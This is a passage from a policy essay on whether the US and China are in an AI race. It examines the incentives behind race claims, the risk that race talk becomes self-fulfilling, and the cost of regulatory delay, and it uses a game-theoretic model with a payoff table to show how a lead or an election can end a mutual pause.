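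But a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning is not evidence that China is racing or that it isn't. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the story of a race with China sincerely believe it. Companies also have conflicting interests in the story. Fear of China, for example, helped produce the export controls that stop Nvidia from selling its best chips there.

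The second claim depends on what China is doing. Its published plans barely mention AGI, but they don't settle the question. Investment is another clue. Transformer reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This suggests that Zhipu had fewer resources, but it is weaker evidence of Zhipu's aims, since a poorer competitor may still be racing.

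Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued for years that the story of an AI race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of talking about a race separately from the risks of having one. Both the talk and the race could encourage developers to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the idea of a race towards permanent dominance, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepted that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's investigation, so these works do not independently confirm one another.

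A false story about an AI race could become true if governments act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. A collection of Cambridge essays raises the same concern, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. There is some anecdotal support from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life harder for people in China arguing for safeguards.

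A story about the other side's intentions doesn't change either side's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. Suppose China will hold back only if it thinks the United States is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If American speeches lower its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, it will race. People who think the story is self-fulfilling are therefore assuming that the race is, or could become, a stag hunt.

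Even a real race wouldn't make every regulation harmful. The June 2026 order asks companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Anthropic has said that American policy should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the review delayed American companies by the full 30 days and Chinese companies not at all, it would reduce a 12-month lead by about a twelfth. The loss would probably be smaller, because a company can keep working on its next model during the review. Opponents who argue that a rule would lose the race need to estimate the delay as well as show that there is a race.

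Little follows from the existence of a race alone. Ferguson, for example, thinks both races are real and dangerous. He concludes that the United States and China should negotiate arms control, and that the companies should make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

### Which questions need more than two players

Two players are enough for some questions, including how one country's lead affects the other's willingness to be careful. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a surprising answer. Suppose losing control of AI would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 2, and the winner takes everything. If the two countries are evenly matched, a mutual pause is stable. Now give one country a lead large enough that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. With the low technological uncertainty used earlier (σ = 0.1),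 the results are:

| | Chance that the country behind wins | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 12% | 0.12 |
| Only the country behind races | 38% | 0.21 |

The trailing country therefore races. The leader still does better by pausing, because its lead is large enough to survive some delay and it fears a disaster more than losing the race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". The pause would have held between equals but fails because one country is ahead, and adding voters to the model wouldn't make that reason any clearer.

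Other questions need more players because someone outside the laboratories and national leaderships can change the answer.

| Question | Are two players enough? | Who else may decide the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does knowing a rival's progress make a race riskier? | Usually | |
| How would leaders respond to a sudden breakthrough abroad? | Usually, if they must respond within days | |
| Will a developer get the data centres it has planned? | No | Residents, utilities and courts |
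| Can a government deliver a cap on AI training? | No | Legislators, ministries and the companies themselves |
| Could a pause last through an election? | No | Voters, opposition parties and donors |

A two-player model would miss how an election can change a country's choice. Suppose the United States and China are evenly matched and have both paused, with C at 2 in each. An American opposition candidate who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and has a C of 1, then wins the election. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country with a C of 1 races whatever its rival does, and China, with a C of 2, would race in response. One election could therefore end the pause in both countries, even though neither the technology nor the balance of power had changed.

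A modeller could add a fixed chance that the candidate wins, but that chance depends on what other people do. The candidate might drop the promise to resume the race if voters liked the pause. AI companies might pay for advertisements against the pause. China would have a reason to admit inspectors shortly before the vote, to show American voters that it was keeping its side of the agreement.
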